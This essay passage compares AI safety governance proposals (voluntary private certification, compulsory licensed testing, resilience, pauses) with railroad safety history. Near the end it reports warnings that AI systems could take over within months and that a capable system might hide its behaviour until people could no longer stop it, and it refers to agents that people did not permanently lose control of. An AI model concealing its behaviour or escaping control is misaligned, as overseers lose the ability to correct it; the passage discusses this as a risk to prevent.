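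Dean Ball proposes to relieve AI developers of some liability in exchange for supervision. The government would authorize several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. A developer could choose whether to join, and if it met the standards, people harmed by customers' misuse of its models could not sue it. Ball thinks competing private bodies could adapt faster than a single government regulator. He would also have them examine a developer's practices as a whole, because rules written for particular models soon go out of date.

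The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient private regulator. Ball recognizes that this could lead to a race to the bottom, and his safeguards include government oversight of the regulators. In 1893, Congress also relied on a private body when it let the American Railway Association choose the height of couplers. That worked well because every railroad needed the same height and anyone could check it with a ruler. An AI certifier would have to judge whether a developer had done enough about risks that experts disagree about. If it judged wrongly, Ball's scheme would already have taken away the victim's right to sue.

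Amodei's plan for testing by licensed organizations would also use private expertise, but developers could not opt out. Compulsory testing looks safer where a mistake could harm millions of people, because the most reckless developers are the least likely to volunteer for supervision. Ball's voluntary system could still be useful for more ordinary misuse, where the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to join.

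### Learning from accidents

Railroads became safer largely because people learned from accidents. Massachusetts companies adopted air brakes after the wreck at Revere, and the accident at Armagh led to a British law on brakes and signals. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think society can manage AI in a broadly similar way. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organizations will limit how fast its effects arrive. Alignment is only one of the defences they favour. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

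The automatic brake, which stops the loose carriages when a train breaks apart, is a good example of resilience. Similarly, a hospital that kept backups and could work without its computers for a day would survive many AI cyberattacks, whoever had built the model. The argument for resilience is strong where capable models are already widely available, since a safer model from one company does not stop a criminal from using another. It also builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea of it as a separate, superintelligent species.

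Some researchers think the most serious AI failure would leave nobody able to apply its lessons. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants to stop the car because slowing down does not help much if the driver cannot see the edge.

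Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He doubts that the United States could slow down long enough on its own, because he thinks many years are necessary and its lead over China is much shorter.

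The disagreement depends partly on whether small failures will precede and resemble large ones. People did not permanently lose control of the OpenAI–Hugging Face agents, and Amodei changed his mind because of what the agents did, so developers have had at least one useful warning. But a more capable system might fail differently, or hide its behaviour until people could no longer stop it. Railroad companies that studied broken bridges did not face this risk of deception.

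Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that AI cannot yet take over research by itself. In their first tests of open-ended work, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, although AI was improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer could check. These results make an immediate, fully automatic acceleration less likely, but they are a poor guide to models even a few months newer. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

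Resilience is worth building on either view, because ordinary cyberattacks and mistakes will happen even if loss of control never does. But if Christiano is right about how soon control could be lost, resilience cannot replace prevention. British inspectors had called for better brakes in their reports long before the Armagh accident, but Parliament acted only after it. To prevent an AI failure that leaves no second chance, lawmakers would have to act on similar warnings before an accident confirmed them.
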